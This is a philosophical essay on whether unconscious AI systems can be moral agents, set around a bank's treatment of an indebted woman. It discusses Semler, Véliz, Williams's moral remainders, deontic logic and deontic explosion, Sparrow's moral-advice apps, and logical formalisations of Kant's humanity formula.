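The robot must first be able to act, and on the standard theory an action comes from beliefs, desires and intentions. Semler argues that these often have no feel. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country and therefore takes her passport to Zurich, but there is nothing it is like for her to hold that belief. Thea can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling a yearning for it. An intention to raise an arm may also involve no experience, even if the arm feels heavy as it rises.

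Kaitlyn and Thea are conscious people, however, and their unfelt states might depend on felt ones. Thea wants the marker because she wants to share what she knows, and perhaps she wants to share it because she would find that fulfilling. Semler answers that the wish to share knowledge is an abstract goal with no particular feel, and that any fulfilment comes later, so it isn't part of wanting the marker. This seems right about the marker but less convincing about whatever Thea wants for its own sake. Regard for a person involves a desire of that second kind.

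The robot is also hypothetical. In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) argues that existing AI systems, including language models, do not act intentionally because they lack mental states. Her claim is about what a machine without consciousness could be, and she thinks engineers are a long way from building such a robot.

### A concept of pain from the outside

Moral agents also need moral concepts. Toddlers can act, but they are not moral agents because they lack these concepts. Semler takes having a concept to mean being able to use it accurately and in sophisticated ways. A person can have the concept of sandpaper without having touched any, provided she knows that it is rough. The concept of a promise might include what it is like to have someone break one, but people can understand what promises are before anyone has broken a promise to them.

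Pain is the hard case because what matters about it seems to be how it feels. Semler replies that there is also a third-person concept of pain, which people use whenever they think about someone else's pain. An agent with only this concept could know that those in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. It would not know what pain feels like, but Semler thinks it would still know enough to work out its obligations and meet them.

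The gap may matter less than Véliz supposes, because many moral reasons are not about pain. Véliz imagines a zombie standing on someone's foot. The person asks it to move because it is hurting her, and it does. Véliz doubts that a creature that has never felt pain is responding to the reason it was given. But as Darwall's version of the case showed, the person can also demand that it move, and an agent could understand her right to do so without knowing how a crushed toe feels. Similarly, the bank's system does not need to have been embarrassed in front of colleagues to understand the debtor's demand that it stop phoning her at work.

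### The blind woman and the colour scientist

The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno, in "Robots and the Limits of Morality" (2016), thinks that feeling is part of the concept of wrongness. To use the concept correctly, he argues, a person must have mastered when certain emotions are called for. He compares it to the concept of red, which he takes to depend partly on the experience of seeing red. His example is a blind woman with a device that identifies the light frequencies of whatever she touches. She could draw most of the conclusions about colours that sighted people draw, but she would not grasp why one colour calms people and another tires them, because those effects depend on how the colours look.

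Semler answers that it is too strict to say the woman lacks the concept of red because she cannot make some inferences. She might even reach the same conclusions another way. She could learn that blue calms people, study what happens in their brains, and guess that red suggests anger because fire and blood are red. An agent without emotions could similarly reason about which acts deserve anger.

But the machine would be reasoning about other people's anger. If the correct use of "wrong" depends on what emotions are appropriate, beings that have emotions would seem to set the standard, and the machine would have to learn it from them. Humans also learn most of their moral concepts from others, so this alone can't disqualify the machine, but it does make it harder to see how the machine could correct its teachers.

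Frank Jackson's 1982 thought experiment about Mary tests the same point. Mary lives in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour vision. Then she leaves and sees something red for the first time. Most people think she learns something, and Jackson originally concluded that the physical facts leave something out. Semler points out that both sides in the debate assume Mary had the concept of red all along, so one can have a concept without the experience that usually goes with it.

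That helps Semler with concepts, but Véliz needs to add only that what Mary was missing can matter morally. Red is a poor test of this because seeing it seldom gives anyone a reason to act. Suppose instead that Mary is a doctor who knows all the science of pain but has never felt any, and one day she breaks her wrist. If she says "I had no idea it was this bad", she thought she understood the reason to relieve pain but had underestimated it, and she may then treat her patients differently.

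Semler could reply that Mary should have known how bad the pain was, because she knew what people will give up to make such pain stop. Semler borrows a point from the philosopher Lidal Dror, who argues that an outsider to someone's oppression may not know exactly what the hurt feels like, but that what matters is that the person was hurt, and perhaps how much. If Mary had already judged correctly how much such pain hurts, she learned nothing from the broken wrist that should change her decisions.

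David Lewis, in "What Experience Teaches" (1988), argued that Mary gains no new facts when she leaves the room, only the abilities to recognise, remember and imagine the experience. This fits Véliz's description of sentience as the basis of an "internal moral lab", in which people imagine what an act would do to someone and flinch. A being without sentience would have to judge the act's effects some other way, such as from a record of how people reacted in similar cases. It could do well where the record is good, but it would be more likely to misjudge someone whose troubles are unusual than a human who can imagine herself in that person's place might be.

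### Responding to moral reasons

Semler distinguishes two parts of responsiveness to moral reasons, noticing a morally relevant fact and treating it as a reason. In her example, Aleks can take a quick path home and injure a bystander, or take a slower one and hurt nobody. He might see the bystander but not treat the injury as a reason against the quick path. Someone else might know that hurting people counts against an action but fail to notice that anyone is in pain because they are bad at reading faces.

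People often notice pain by feeling something themselves, but Semler argues that they can also hear about it from someone else, or recognise a violation of rights from a written description. She says it matters that the agent gets the information, not how it does so.

Véliz objects that an agent changes what it does for a reason only if it feels the reason's pull. Semler grants that humans often feel it, and that feelings make them quicker and more accurate. But people also reach moral decisions in a detached frame of mind, and sometimes they have to decide against the reason that pulls hardest. Semler says that if we learned someone had made a series of careful moral decisions with no feelings influencing her, we would not conclude that she had been unresponsive to reasons.

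This is persuasive about single decisions. It is harder to say whether it holds for a whole life without feeling, because the detached judge learned what matters when she wasn't detached. Semler's robot would have had to learn it some other way.

### Explaining why an act is wrong

An agent could respond correctly to moral reasons by following a very good rulebook and still not understand them. For moral understanding, Semler uses a list of six abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills, who was her other supervisor. Suppose that a debt collector should not phone the woman today, because she is in a mental health crisis and cannot cope with demands for money. Someone who understands why can do the following:

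- follow this explanation when another person gives it
- give the explanation in her own words
- conclude from the facts about the crisis that he should not phone
- reach the corresponding conclusion in a similar case, such as that of a man whose wife died this morning
- supply the right explanation when told only that he should not phone the woman
- supply the right explanation in the similar case

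Semler argues that none of these requires consciousness, since they all consist in seeing how reasons and conclusions relate. An examiner could also check them.

However, the list assumes that the agent already grasps the reason itself. Véliz would say that a machine could connect "she cannot cope" to "do not phone" in every case anyone tried and still not know what it is to be unable to cope. Some philosophers also require more for moral understanding. Paulina Sliwa thinks that feelings can help people grasp more fully what makes an act wrong. But she allows several routes to moral understanding, and Semler concludes that an agent without feelings could rely on the others, though Semler admits that its understanding might be less rich.

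### Pains that nobody in the room has felt

Understanding a pain can't require having had that same pain, or hardly anyone could understand anyone else. Véliz acknowledges this, noting that someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour and want to relieve her pain. Véliz says it is enough to have some sense of what pleasure and pain are like, although people who have been through something similar will usually understand better.

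Semler doubts that having a few feelings of one's own can explain how one understands so many different experiences. Mel has been sad, but a friend with depression could reasonably object if Mel claimed on that basis to understand what depression is like. Someone who has never been a refugee can understand that being one is morally significant. People also understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, though they cannot imagine what an octopus feels. In each case, Semler thinks, the understanding comes from knowing about the other's situation rather than from extending one's own experience.

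All the people in these examples have felt something, as Semler admits. Véliz could use Hume to explain why this might matter, since having a little experience of a kind might be different from having none. Hume thought that someone who had seen every shade of blue except one could probably imagine the missing shade, but that a person born blind could form no idea of colour at all.

Even so, premise 1 is too strong as it stands. A few people are born unable to feel physical pain, and it would be strange to conclude that they can't understand why it is wrong to break someone's arm. Véliz could widen the premise to cover other feelings, since such people have known fear and grief. But then she allows that someone can learn from grief what is bad about a burn, and most of that understanding must come from what the person learns about burns. Semler has the stronger argument here. Feeling plainly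 helps people understand one another, but Véliz has not shown that an agent without feeling would understand too little to be responsible.

An anonymous Oxford examination essay, *Are current AIs moral agents?*, tries to refute Véliz more directly. It imagines a man, Joe, who takes a treatment that removes all pleasure and pain, and who eventually forgets what they were like. The essay argues that people would still blame Joe if he then assassinated someone because he wrongly believed it would benefit humanity. They probably would, but Joe had a normal life before the treatment. The essay also supposes that he still feels bad for people in pain, so he still has some of the feeling the treatment was meant to remove.

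### What valuing requires

Even if a machine could understand why an act is wrong, it might not care, and the second half of Véliz's argument would then still exclude it. She says that for a machine that feels nothing, values can at most be items on a list, perhaps each with a number for its weight.

Premise 3, that nothing can value without feeling, is most convincing if feeling is part of what valuing means. Samuel Scheffler's "Valuing" (2010) gives such an account. Someone who values a friendship believes it is worth having, treats it as a reason to do things, and is liable to be hurt if her friend ignores her and worried if he falls ill. A machine without feelings cannot value anything in this sense. But premise 4 would then mean that acting for a moral reason also requires being liable to such feelings, which is much less clear. A woman who hands in a stranger's wallet acts on the fact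 that he will want it back, and it seems to make no difference whether she would be upset if he never got it.

Valuing something could instead mean consistently giving it weight in one's decisions for its own sake. Premise 4 then looks right, but a machine might be able to value things in this way, so premise 3 needs an argument that Véliz doesn't supply. Her conclusion follows only if both premises are true in the same sense of "value".

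Semler's own answer is that few philosophers now believe people do everything for their own pleasure. If some people help others simply because it is right, or for the others' sake, then good feelings cannot be the only possible motive. But Véliz can accept this. A mother who wants her sick child to recover wants it for the child's sake, not to relieve her own fear, yet the fear may still be part of what it is to want it.

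Semler more helpfully suggests that an agent without consciousness could desire that others be well off. It might even have more such desires than selfish ones, since satisfying the selfish ones would bring it no pleasure. She adopts a view on which a state counts as a desire because of its role in producing action, regardless of how it feels.

*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) uses "functional valence" for states that play the role of feeling good or bad, except for whatever part of that role makes a state conscious. A system might have something like this if bad news about the woman redirected its attention and made it try something else. The paper treats functional valence as necessary but not sufficient for sentience. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) describes a critic who denies that unconscious states are good or bad for anyone. According to this critic, they have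 only "proto-valence", meaning that they would be good or bad if they became conscious. Semler can accept either description, so long as the state moves the agent to act. Véliz would have to hold that proto-valence is not enough for valuing.

### A conscious machine that values nothing

Véliz requires sentience and not just consciousness, because a being might be conscious without anything ever feeling good or bad to it. Philosophers call such a being a Vulcan, after the unemotional species in *Star Trek*. In *Reality+* (2022), David Chalmers supposes that Vulcans could still have serious goals, including helping those around them. If that is possible, a being doesn't need to feel pleasure or pain to have moral aims, although it might need to be conscious.

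Jan Henrik Wasserziehr, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argues in "Are Conscious Machines Valuers?" (2026) that a conscious machine might not value anything. He starts from the theory that the right kind of computation, described at a fairly general level, is enough for consciousness. Even if this theory is correct, he argues, there is no reason to assume that the resulting experiences would feel good or bad by default, because good and bad feelings presuppose a being for whom things can be good or bad in their own right. Dehydration is bad for a dog whatever anybody else wants, whereas a flat battery is bad for a phone only because its owner wants to use it.

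Wasserziehr (2025), in *The moral ambiguity of the AI consciousness debate*, argues that nobody has a persuasive account of how good and bad feelings could arise in an artificial system. That is a reason for caution about claims that they have arisen, but it doesn't show that they never will. On a rival theory, such feelings are simply a system's signals that things are going better or worse than its goals require, and many learning programs have signals like that. Wasserziehr could answer that a program's goals come from its makers. But evolution gave animals many of their goals, so he would have to explain why a living body makes the difference. If he is right that it does, engineers could build a conscious machine that still didn't meet Véliz's requirement.

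Most writing on Vulcans and zombies asks whether they would matter morally. In *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies*, Shepherd (2024) reports that many philosophers think a being needs good or bad experiences to have well-being or moral status, some think consciousness of any kind is what counts, and few think neither is necessary. Whether a being matters morally is a separate question from whether it can have regard for others. People owe a newborn baby a great deal, though the baby can't yet have regard for anyone. Semler's robot might instead have duties to people who owe it nothing.

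*Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two Vatican departments published in January 2025, holds that, between a human and a machine, only the human is truly a moral agent, who decides freely and takes responsibility for the consequences. It adds that no device working only with data can match what people learn from an illness or a reconciliation. The later *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is about safeguarding the human person in the time of AI.

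The remark about illness is close to premise 1, and Semler's examples count against it in the same way. The claim about freedom rests instead on a religious view of the person as a unity of body and soul. Showing that a machine could understand pain from the outside would not refute that claim, but people who don't share the religious view have little reason to accept it.

### Regard or competence

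Semler's main example of acting for a moral reason is an agent that helps a stranger because it believes that helping is right and wants to do what is right. This agent is much like Stocker's hospital visitor. Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that someone whose only basic motive is to do the right thing, whatever that turns out to be, makes a fetish of morality, whereas good people care directly about those they help. Semler's agent has moral competence and may deserve praise, but the stranger is only an occasion for it to do something right.

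An agent that wanted the stranger to be well off, and wanted this for its own sake, would come much closer to regard. So would a debt-collection system that spared the woman its letters because of what they do to her, even when this cost the bank money. Someone who agrees with Véliz will object that wanting a thing for its own sake already involves feeling. Thea's marker doesn't resolve this objection, and neither side has a decisive argument.

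Semler also doesn't see why a lack of feeling should excuse such an agent from responsibility. She describes a zombie that has injured someone, knows that this was wrong, can explain why, and offers compensation. She concedes that philosophers who base responsibility on emotions, as Strawson did, will disagree. She also concedes that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, which makes her case partly speculative. She concludes, more modestly, that anyone who thinks consciousness is necessary must now explain what it adds.

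In her thesis, Semler also argues that a lack of consciousness would keep even a genuine artificial moral agent out of some roles in the moral community. She is stricter about existing systems, arguing that handing them moral decisions is wrong even if their answers are accurate and reliable, because it substitutes mere behaviour for what should have been a moral action. On this view, the bank loses something when software replaces a clerk who decides to leave the woman alone, even if the software reaches the same result. The woman might still prefer the software if the clerk often made the wrong decision.

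## Whether a logical system can take moral struggle seriously

The decisions so far have been the bank's, but the woman must also decide whether to stop sending money to her father so that she can clear her arrears. She might lie awake, change her mind twice in a week, and feel afterwards that she has let somebody down whichever she chose. A budgeting program could answer in a second by comparing the interest on her debts with what her father would lose. Some philosophers think that such an answer would miss something important even if it were correct. It may treat the duty she doesn't fulfil as if it no longer existed, or treat a decision that only she can make as one that anyone could make for her.

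### The duty that loses

The British philosopher Bernard Williams compared moral conflicts with conflicts of belief and of desire in *Ethical consistency* (1965). If the woman believes that her bank closes at four and also that it closes at five, she drops one belief when she reads the sign on the door, and has no reason to miss it. But if she wants to live by the sea and also near her father, and moves to be near him, she may go on missing the sea. Williams thought that duties are more like desires in this respect. If she pays the bank, her father's claim on her does not turn out to have been a mistake.

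The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* gives the example of a ship's officer in an overcrowded lifeboat who beats drowning people away with an oar because the boat cannot hold them. He saves as many lives as anyone could have, but the memory torments him. Someone who told him not to give it a second thought because he had done what morality required would have misunderstood his situation. Williams called this feeling agent-regret, meaning regret that one did something oneself, not only that it happened. A driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own can feel it too.

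The moral remainder in the woman's case would therefore have two parts. She may still owe her father something, such as an explanation now and more money once she has recovered. She may also rightly regret having failed him.

Williams took such reactions as evidence that both duties were real. Cholbi (2016), in *The denial of moral dilemmas as a regulative ideal*, sets out the argument in steps, which go roughly like this:

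1. A person seems to have two duties and can meet only one.
2. Whichever she meets, she will have reason to reproach herself.
3. She has reason to reproach herself only if she has acted wrongly.
4. So she will have acted wrongly whichever she meets, and the dilemma was genuine.

Philosophers who deny that genuine dilemmas exist usually reject step 3. Guilt may imply wrongdoing, but regret and the wish to make amends need not. Fives (2024) makes the related complaint that Williams still has to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a reason that was outweighed.

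Cholbi explains the self-reproach differently. He thinks people deliberate on the assumption that every dilemma has a solution, although they cannot know this. A dilemma that looks insoluble threatens the ideal of solving every dilemma, so a person can feel that she has let morality down even when she chose well. This seems too intellectual to explain the self-reproach of the lifeboat officer, who is thinking about the people he hit. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a Nazi forces a mother to choose which of her children will die, and Cholbi concedes that the ideal of solving every dilemma was probably the furthest thing from her mind.

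But both camps agree on step 2, so we can use it to test a machine's advice. If a program told the woman she had nothing to regret because she had picked the option with the higher score, it would be wrong on either view.

### What a conflict does to a logic

It is harder than one might expect to write her situation down as logic. Deontic logic is formal logic with operators for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. Logicians write OA for "it is obligatory that A". Let A be "she sends her father the money". The system that textbooks call standard deontic logic has an axiom on which A and not-A cannot both be obligatory. This is what happens when someone enters both of her duties:

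1. She ought to send the money (OA).
2. She ought not to send it, because she ought to use it for her arrears (O not-A).
3. By the axiom and line 1, it is not the case that she ought not to send it.

Lines 2 and 3 contradict each other, so the axiom rules out her predicament before anyone has examined it. Yet *Normative conflicts and the logic of 'ought'* (2009) observes that such conflicts seem common.

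The obvious remedy is to drop the axiom, but two other rules then cause trouble. Agglomeration is the rule that if A is obligatory and B is obligatory, then "A and B" is obligatory. Inheritance is the rule that whatever follows logically from something obligatory is obligatory too. Both sound harmless. With the axiom gone, they give this result:

1. She ought to send the money (OA).
2. She ought not to send it (O not-A).
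3. She ought to send it and not send it, by agglomeration.
4. "She sends it and does not send it" is a contradiction, and in classical logic a contradiction implies everything, including that she burns down the bank.
5. She ought to burn down the bank, by inheritance.

The same steps prove that she ought not to burn it down and that she ought to do every other act, a result logicians call deontic explosion.

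Williams thought that lines 1 and 2 misdescribe the case. The woman's duties to help her father and to pay her debts are logically compatible. She can't meet both because she doesn't have enough money, and with another hundred pounds a month she could. He said the same of Agamemnon, the Greek commander, who ought to lead his fleet to Troy and ought not to kill his daughter, but a goddess will not let the fleet sail unless he kills her.

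*Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* (Beirlaen, 2011) shows that redescribing the conflict does not remove the contradiction. If she ought to support her father and ought to clear her arrears, then by agglomeration she ought to do both. But she can't do both, so if "ought" implies "can", it is false that she ought to. Williams therefore gave up agglomeration. He argued that people in a conflict think they ought to do each of two things, but never think they ought to do both.

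Beirlaen considers this too crude and shows why with an example from the philosopher John Horty. Smith's country requires him to fight in the army or perform alternative service. Smith is a pacifist, so he ought not to fight. He plainly ought to perform the alternative service, but deriving this requires combining his two duties, which a logic without agglomeration cannot do.

Beirlaen proposes to combine duties only when the person can meet both. This handles Smith's case, but the explosion returns if the system keeps inheritance, which Smith's case also needs. From "she ought to support her father", inheritance gives "she ought to support her father or burn down the bank". She could meet both this duty and her duty to pay her arrears by paying and then burning down the bank, so the rule combines them. Since she can't both pay and support her father, she can meet the combined duty only if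 she burns down the bank.

### A logic that can hold two duties

Bas van Fraassen proposed a better repair in "Values and the Heart's Command" (1973), and Horty developed it in "Reasoning with Moral Conflicts" (2003). Put simply, it works in three stages:

1. List the duties as they originally stand, without deriving anything from them.
2. Find each group of duties that the person could meet together, and that would become impossible to meet if one added any other duty on the list.
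3. Count something as obligatory if at least one of these groups requires it.

Smith's two duties form one group, which requires alternative service. The woman's two duties fall into separate groups. So she ought to support her father and she ought to clear her arrears, but no group requires her to do both, and none requires arson. The logic can now represent her conflict without implying that she ought to do everything. *Avoiding Deontic Explosion by Contextually Restricting Aggregation* (Meheus, Beirlaen and Van De Putte, 2010) presents a different system with a similar aim, which combines duties as far as possible.

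Horty also describes a stricter version, in which something is obligatory only if every group requires it. The woman then has a single duty, to support her father or clear her arrears, and she fully meets it by doing either. This is tidier, but her father no longer has a separate claim on her, so she has no reason to apologise to him if she pays the arrears instead. The choice between "at least one" and "every" determines whether there are moral remainders at all, so whoever programs the system has to make it on moral grounds.

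If the programmer chooses the version that keeps both duties, the system could accurately tell the woman that she has two duties and cannot meet them both. If she paid the bank, the system would still list the duty to her father and could suggest that she explain things to him, which covers much of what she still owes. Matchett (2011), in *Ethics, Logical Consistency, and Practical Deliberation*, grants that even regret makes sense under a logic of this kind, because it keeps the duty that someone failed to meet.

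Matchett objects that the system doesn't address what the person finds difficult. It cannot tell Agamemnon which duty to act on, or explain why he chose as he did and how the choice changed him. If an engineer added a ranking of duties, the system would produce an answer, but it would be using somebody else's priorities to decide how far the woman's father's needs should come before her debts, which is what she is trying to work out. Without a ranking, the system leaves her question open, which may be better if the question is hers to settle.

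### The son who asked an app

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) imagines a man called Adam whose father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, Zack will probably die and his organs could save three people. If treatment continues, Zack will probably live another ten years in poorer health. Zack left no instructions. As a philosopher, he taught that people should do what is best for the greatest number, but in his own life he often put his family first. Adam loves his father and can't decide. He installs an app that accurately predicts what a panel of ethics experts would advise, does what it suggests, and sleeps well that night.

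Sparrow expects readers to find this shallow. He contrasts Adam with Brian, who uses an app to work out compound interest on a mortgage, and Charles, who lets a mechanic diagnose his car. Neither Brian nor Charles seems shallow. If the advice is bad, each can tell himself that he made a sensible choice on the information he had. Adam can't console himself this way, because any remorse he feels will be about what he did to his father.

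Sparrow takes his explanation from the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita. Any competent person could do Brian's calculation for him and nothing would be lost, but someone facing a moral dilemma cannot hand it over to anyone else. Sparrow still thinks there are right and wrong answers, but he considers sentimental or mean thinking about one's father a way of being wrong in itself, rather than a cause of error. Even if an app gave Adam the correct verdict, he would still have to think the dilemma through himself.

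This is a convincing criticism of Adam, but it has little to do with machines. He would have been just as shallow if he had telephoned the panel of experts and obeyed them. The case shows that nobody should make such a decision for another person, and a system could in principle be built to act on that.

Sparrow has two further arguments that do concern machines, one of which is about moral authority. A woman who once had to make this decision about her own mother may have more to say to Adam than a stranger who says the same sentence, because her life gives her words authority and she stands behind them. Sparrow remarks that a sentiment can be profound when a moral exemplar expresses it and banal on a tea towel. He thinks a machine can offer moral advice only in the way a book can, because it has not lived a life that could show it understands what is at stake.

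Sparrow's other argument is that a decision could be a machine's own, in the sense that Adam's is his, only if people could make sense of the machine feeling remorse. They would have to be able to imagine guilt blighting its life, or forgiveness transforming it. Sparrow also holds that people recognise remorse in faces, bodies and tones of voice, and can call it genuine only where they could also tell if it were false. He thinks no amount of output from a machine would let them tell the difference.

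Media Evolution's *On AI moral advisors for sustainability* objects that readers often judge a writer wise or compassionate from the text alone, and that a paralysed veteran speaking through a synthetic voice could still give good moral advice. Sparrow could answer that people know the writer and the veteran have led human lives. That seems right, but it means that an adviser's life matters more than their face. Sparrow's claim about remorse also depends on an idea he takes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, that the distinction between real and sham feeling is meaningless if nobody could ever draw it. Someone who thinks a being either feels remorse or doesn't, whatever others can detect, will reject this idea.

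### An adviser who knows Adam

Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, changes the story so that an AI called Hal has spent enough time with Adam to predict most of his choices. Adam is distressed and running out of time. He considers flipping a coin, but that seems flippant, so he wonders whom he could ask. Only Adam knew his father well, and Hal knows Adam better than anyone else does. Adam therefore asks Hal what he should do in light of his own values and his father's, knowing that he will have to live with the result.

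Adam does seem less open to criticism here, and the decision is still his. But he is stuck because what he cares about does not yet settle the matter, so Hal's prediction from his past choices may only tell him what he would have done before he had to think this hard. Sparrow notes that people can show a new side of themselves in how they respond to a dilemma. At the bedside, Adam might find that his father's principles matter more or less to him than he had thought. Hal would help him more by reminding him of things he had forgotten than by predicting his decision.

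Gogoshin also doubts that moral advice must come from someone who has lived a life. Someone may read a moral message on a tea towel, know nothing about who put it there, and still conclude that she should take it seriously in her own relationships. This is a good reply to Sparrow about the content of advice. It doesn't cover cases in which people want to hear from someone who has been through the same thing, such as losing a father, because a false claim to have had that experience would be worthless for that purpose.

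Gogoshin suggests that even if human morality depends on remorse, a machine incapable of remorse might still notice what matters morally and be moved by it. It might also be better than people at following its own advice, since most human wrongdoing comes from weakness, selfishness and inattention rather than from not knowing what is right. Gogoshin concedes that Hal may have no values of its own. This is a large concession, because an adviser without values can help Adam live by his but cannot care what happens to Zack.

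### Who answers for the advice

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, extend the argument from decisions to assertions. They rely on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something is an act one can be called to account for. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire doesn't really mean it, because he has no idea that he ought to leave. A parrot that squawks "that is red" whenever it sees something red reliably indicates the color but makes no claim. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that if machines cannot be responsible for what they do, they cannot assert anything either. On this view, a machine's output gives people reason to believe something only if a human being vouches for it.

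This conclusion depends on the claim that machines are not responsible, not on Sparrow's view about faces and bodies, which the paper admits is controversial. Semler's robot, which admits a wrong and offers compensation, is meant to challenge the claim about responsibility. The paper also points out that ChatGPT cannot stop when a light turns red, and takes this to count against its having the concept. Driverless cars do stop at red lights, so the argument has to rest mainly on responsibility.

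The argument identifies a real problem for existing systems. Suppose a chatbot on the bank's website tells the woman that she has to put herself first and that her father will understand. A friend who said this would have to face her if it went badly, but the chatbot won't, and perhaps nobody at the bank ever considered whether her father would understand. Someone at the bank could vouch for what the chatbot tells customers about interest rates after watching it give correct answers for a year. It is hard to see how anyone could vouch in the same way for a claim about what she owes her family.

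She could still use what the chatbot wrote. If it asked whether her father knew about her debts, she could see for herself that the question was a good one, so she would need to trust the chatbot much less than if it had given her a verdict.

### What people learn from one another

The psychologist M. J. Crockett makes a broader case for the human teacher in *What AI Can't Know*, an essay published in the Buddhist magazine Lion's Roar in December 2026. Crockett argues that ethical wisdom is embodied and relational, and that people pass it on "warm hand to warm hand". Crockett is responding to AI companies that look to Buddhism for help in making their systems good, and to Buddhist teachers who are commissioning digital avatars of themselves. Crockett accepts that an AI teacher has some appeal, since it could quote any scripture at any hour and would have none of the fears and cravings that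 make it hard for people to be good.

Against this, Crockett describes spending time with the Zen teacher Roshi Joan Halifax a few days before Halifax had heart surgery she might not have survived. Crockett was distracted, and worried for weeks about having wasted what could have been their last time together. Nobody had broken a promise or chosen the wrong option, so a list of duties probably wouldn't explain the worry, which makes sense only for someone who has limited time with a person who will die.

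Crockett also recalls the relief of learning from Buddhist teaching that there are no perfect right answers, and says that this teaching tends to answer questions about goodness with more questions. On that view, a machine that answered every moral question would give people the wrong idea of morality, however good its answers were. This objection applies more to products that work that way than to machines in general, since a chatbot can also reply with a question. The story about the aspens raises a more basic objection, but while it is good evidence about how people come to understand such things, it is weaker evidence that nothing else could.

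### Having a struggle and respecting someone else's

Sparrow and Crockett mostly describe what it takes to have a moral struggle, or to have learned from one. The woman needs the bank's system to respect her struggles, not to have its own, and respecting them has different requirements.

Cholbi's account of dilemmas helps to explain how. He argues that a dilemma always belongs to a particular person, as a headache does. That person has to reach a verdict, and it makes sense for her to judge herself by whether she got it right. Cholbi thinks outsiders should respond mainly with sympathy and solidarity, even if they know as much as she does and would have chosen differently. An outsider who focuses on whether she chose correctly is treating her reasons for settling the matter as if they were his own. Cholbi makes exceptions, notably for people who brought the dilemma on themselves, and he allows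 outsiders to give an opinion when asked.

A system can do part of this without feeling anything. It can withhold its verdict, give her time, and tell her what she needs to know, such as whether the bank would accept smaller payments for six months, which might remove the conflict. It can also avoid arranging the options so that the one that suits the bank looks like the only responsible one. *AI Moral Enhancement* goes further and proposes several AI discussion partners trained in different wisdom traditions, instead of a single oracle with the right answers. She might find that useful, though it might also exhaust her while she is ill.

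A system can hand a moral decision to a human without leaving it to the person who faces it. Dorfler and Cuthbert (2024) argue for keeping most moral issues in human hands, but a woman deciding whether to give her father money is no better off if a bank officer, rather than the system, decides that he must manage without it. Saying "it's your decision" and closing the chat doesn't show respect either, because someone in a mental health crisis may need help to think before they can decide anything.

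Sympathy is more difficult for a machine. Cholbi thinks that expressing sympathy is not enough. A person who says kind things about someone's dilemma while privately judging her has reason to reproach himself, even if she never finds out. If sympathy is a feeling, a logic-driven system has none and can at most avoid pretending. If sympathy means recognising how hard her position is and wanting things to go well for her, whether a machine can sympathise depends on whether it can want anything for someone's sake, and Semler and Véliz disagree about that.

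Either way, whoever responds to her has to see that she faces a hard choice. Cholbi's example of someone who doesn't is a dogmatic opponent of abortion, who feels no sympathy for a woman torn about having one because he sees nothing to be torn about. Similarly, a scoring program that counts the customer's money for her father as spare income has no entry for a duty to him, so it registers no conflict and treats her as someone who could pay and hasn't. A system that used the logic of van Fraassen and Horty could at least represent both duties, provided that someone or something had first noticed that the monthly transfer to an elderly man was more than an ordinary expense.

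## What moral theories written as logic can derive

The logic of van Fraassen and Horty starts from duties that somebody has already listed, whereas Kant's formulas are meant to show which duties people have. If a computer could apply them, a logic-driven system might work out what the bank owes the woman. In 2006, Thomas Powers sketched three ways of writing the universal law formula as logic, but Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, note that they remained sketches. Other researchers have since written out both of Kant's formulas in full. Their systems are useful evidence because anyone can read every premise and check what follows from it.

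### Means, ends and a bunch of flowers

Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, turned the humanity formula into a program. They wanted something that robots could use, and did not claim to have interpreted Kant correctly. Before the program can judge an action, a person has to describe the situation by listing:

- the possible actions and any background conditions
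- the consequences, with an equation for what brings each one about
- the people who count morally
- which actions and consequences affect which people, with a plus or a minus for each
- the goals of each action

For example, pressing a switch turns on a light if the bulb works, and the light lets someone read. Reading is the goal and gets a plus for the reader. The program identifies causes by checking what would have happened without them. Pressing the switch is a cause of the reading because the person would not have read otherwise.

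The central rule is that an action that treats a person as a means must also treat her as an end. An action treats her as an end if at least one of its goals is good for her and none is bad for her. Suppose Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be happy to see Alice so pleased. Everybody gains, but the action is impermissible because Alice's happiness is only Bob's way of pleasing Celia. If Bob also has Alice's happiness as a goal, the action is permissible. Utilitarianism, which judges acts by their overall results, would allow it in both cases.

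The flowers example shows that a logic can represent something like acting for a person's sake. But it does so by checking whether the person's good is on a list of goals, and somebody has to write that list. A bank could make its letters to the woman permissible by adding "she becomes free of debt" to the goals, without changing the letters.

### Two verdicts on one trolley

Lindner and Bentzen define "treating someone as a means" in two ways, and the trolley problem shows the difference. A runaway tram is heading for five people. Pulling a lever would send it down another track, where it would kill one person. The model has a single action, pulling the lever, and its goal is that the five survive. In the model, survival is good for each of the six people and death is bad.

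On the first reading, an action treats a person as a means if something that affects her helps to bring about the goal. The sixth person's death does not help to save anyone, since the five would live even if she survived. Pulling the lever therefore does not treat her as a means, and it is permissible.

On the second reading, an action treats a person as a means if any of its direct consequences affects her, even if that consequence doesn't help achieve a goal. Pulling the lever kills the sixth person, and none of the action's goals is good for her, so it is impermissible. Lindner and Bentzen think the first reading is closer to what people ordinarily mean by "means", and the second to what some people expect of a Kantian. They leave the choice to whoever builds the model, so that person decides whether the lever may be pulled, although the program was supposed to decide this.

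The modeller also enters the pluses and minuses by hand, and small changes to them can reverse the verdict. If the modeller forgot to record that death affects the sixth person, the program would treat her as unaffected and allow pulling the lever on both readings. If the modeller recorded survival as bad for one of the five, pulling it would be impermissible on both.

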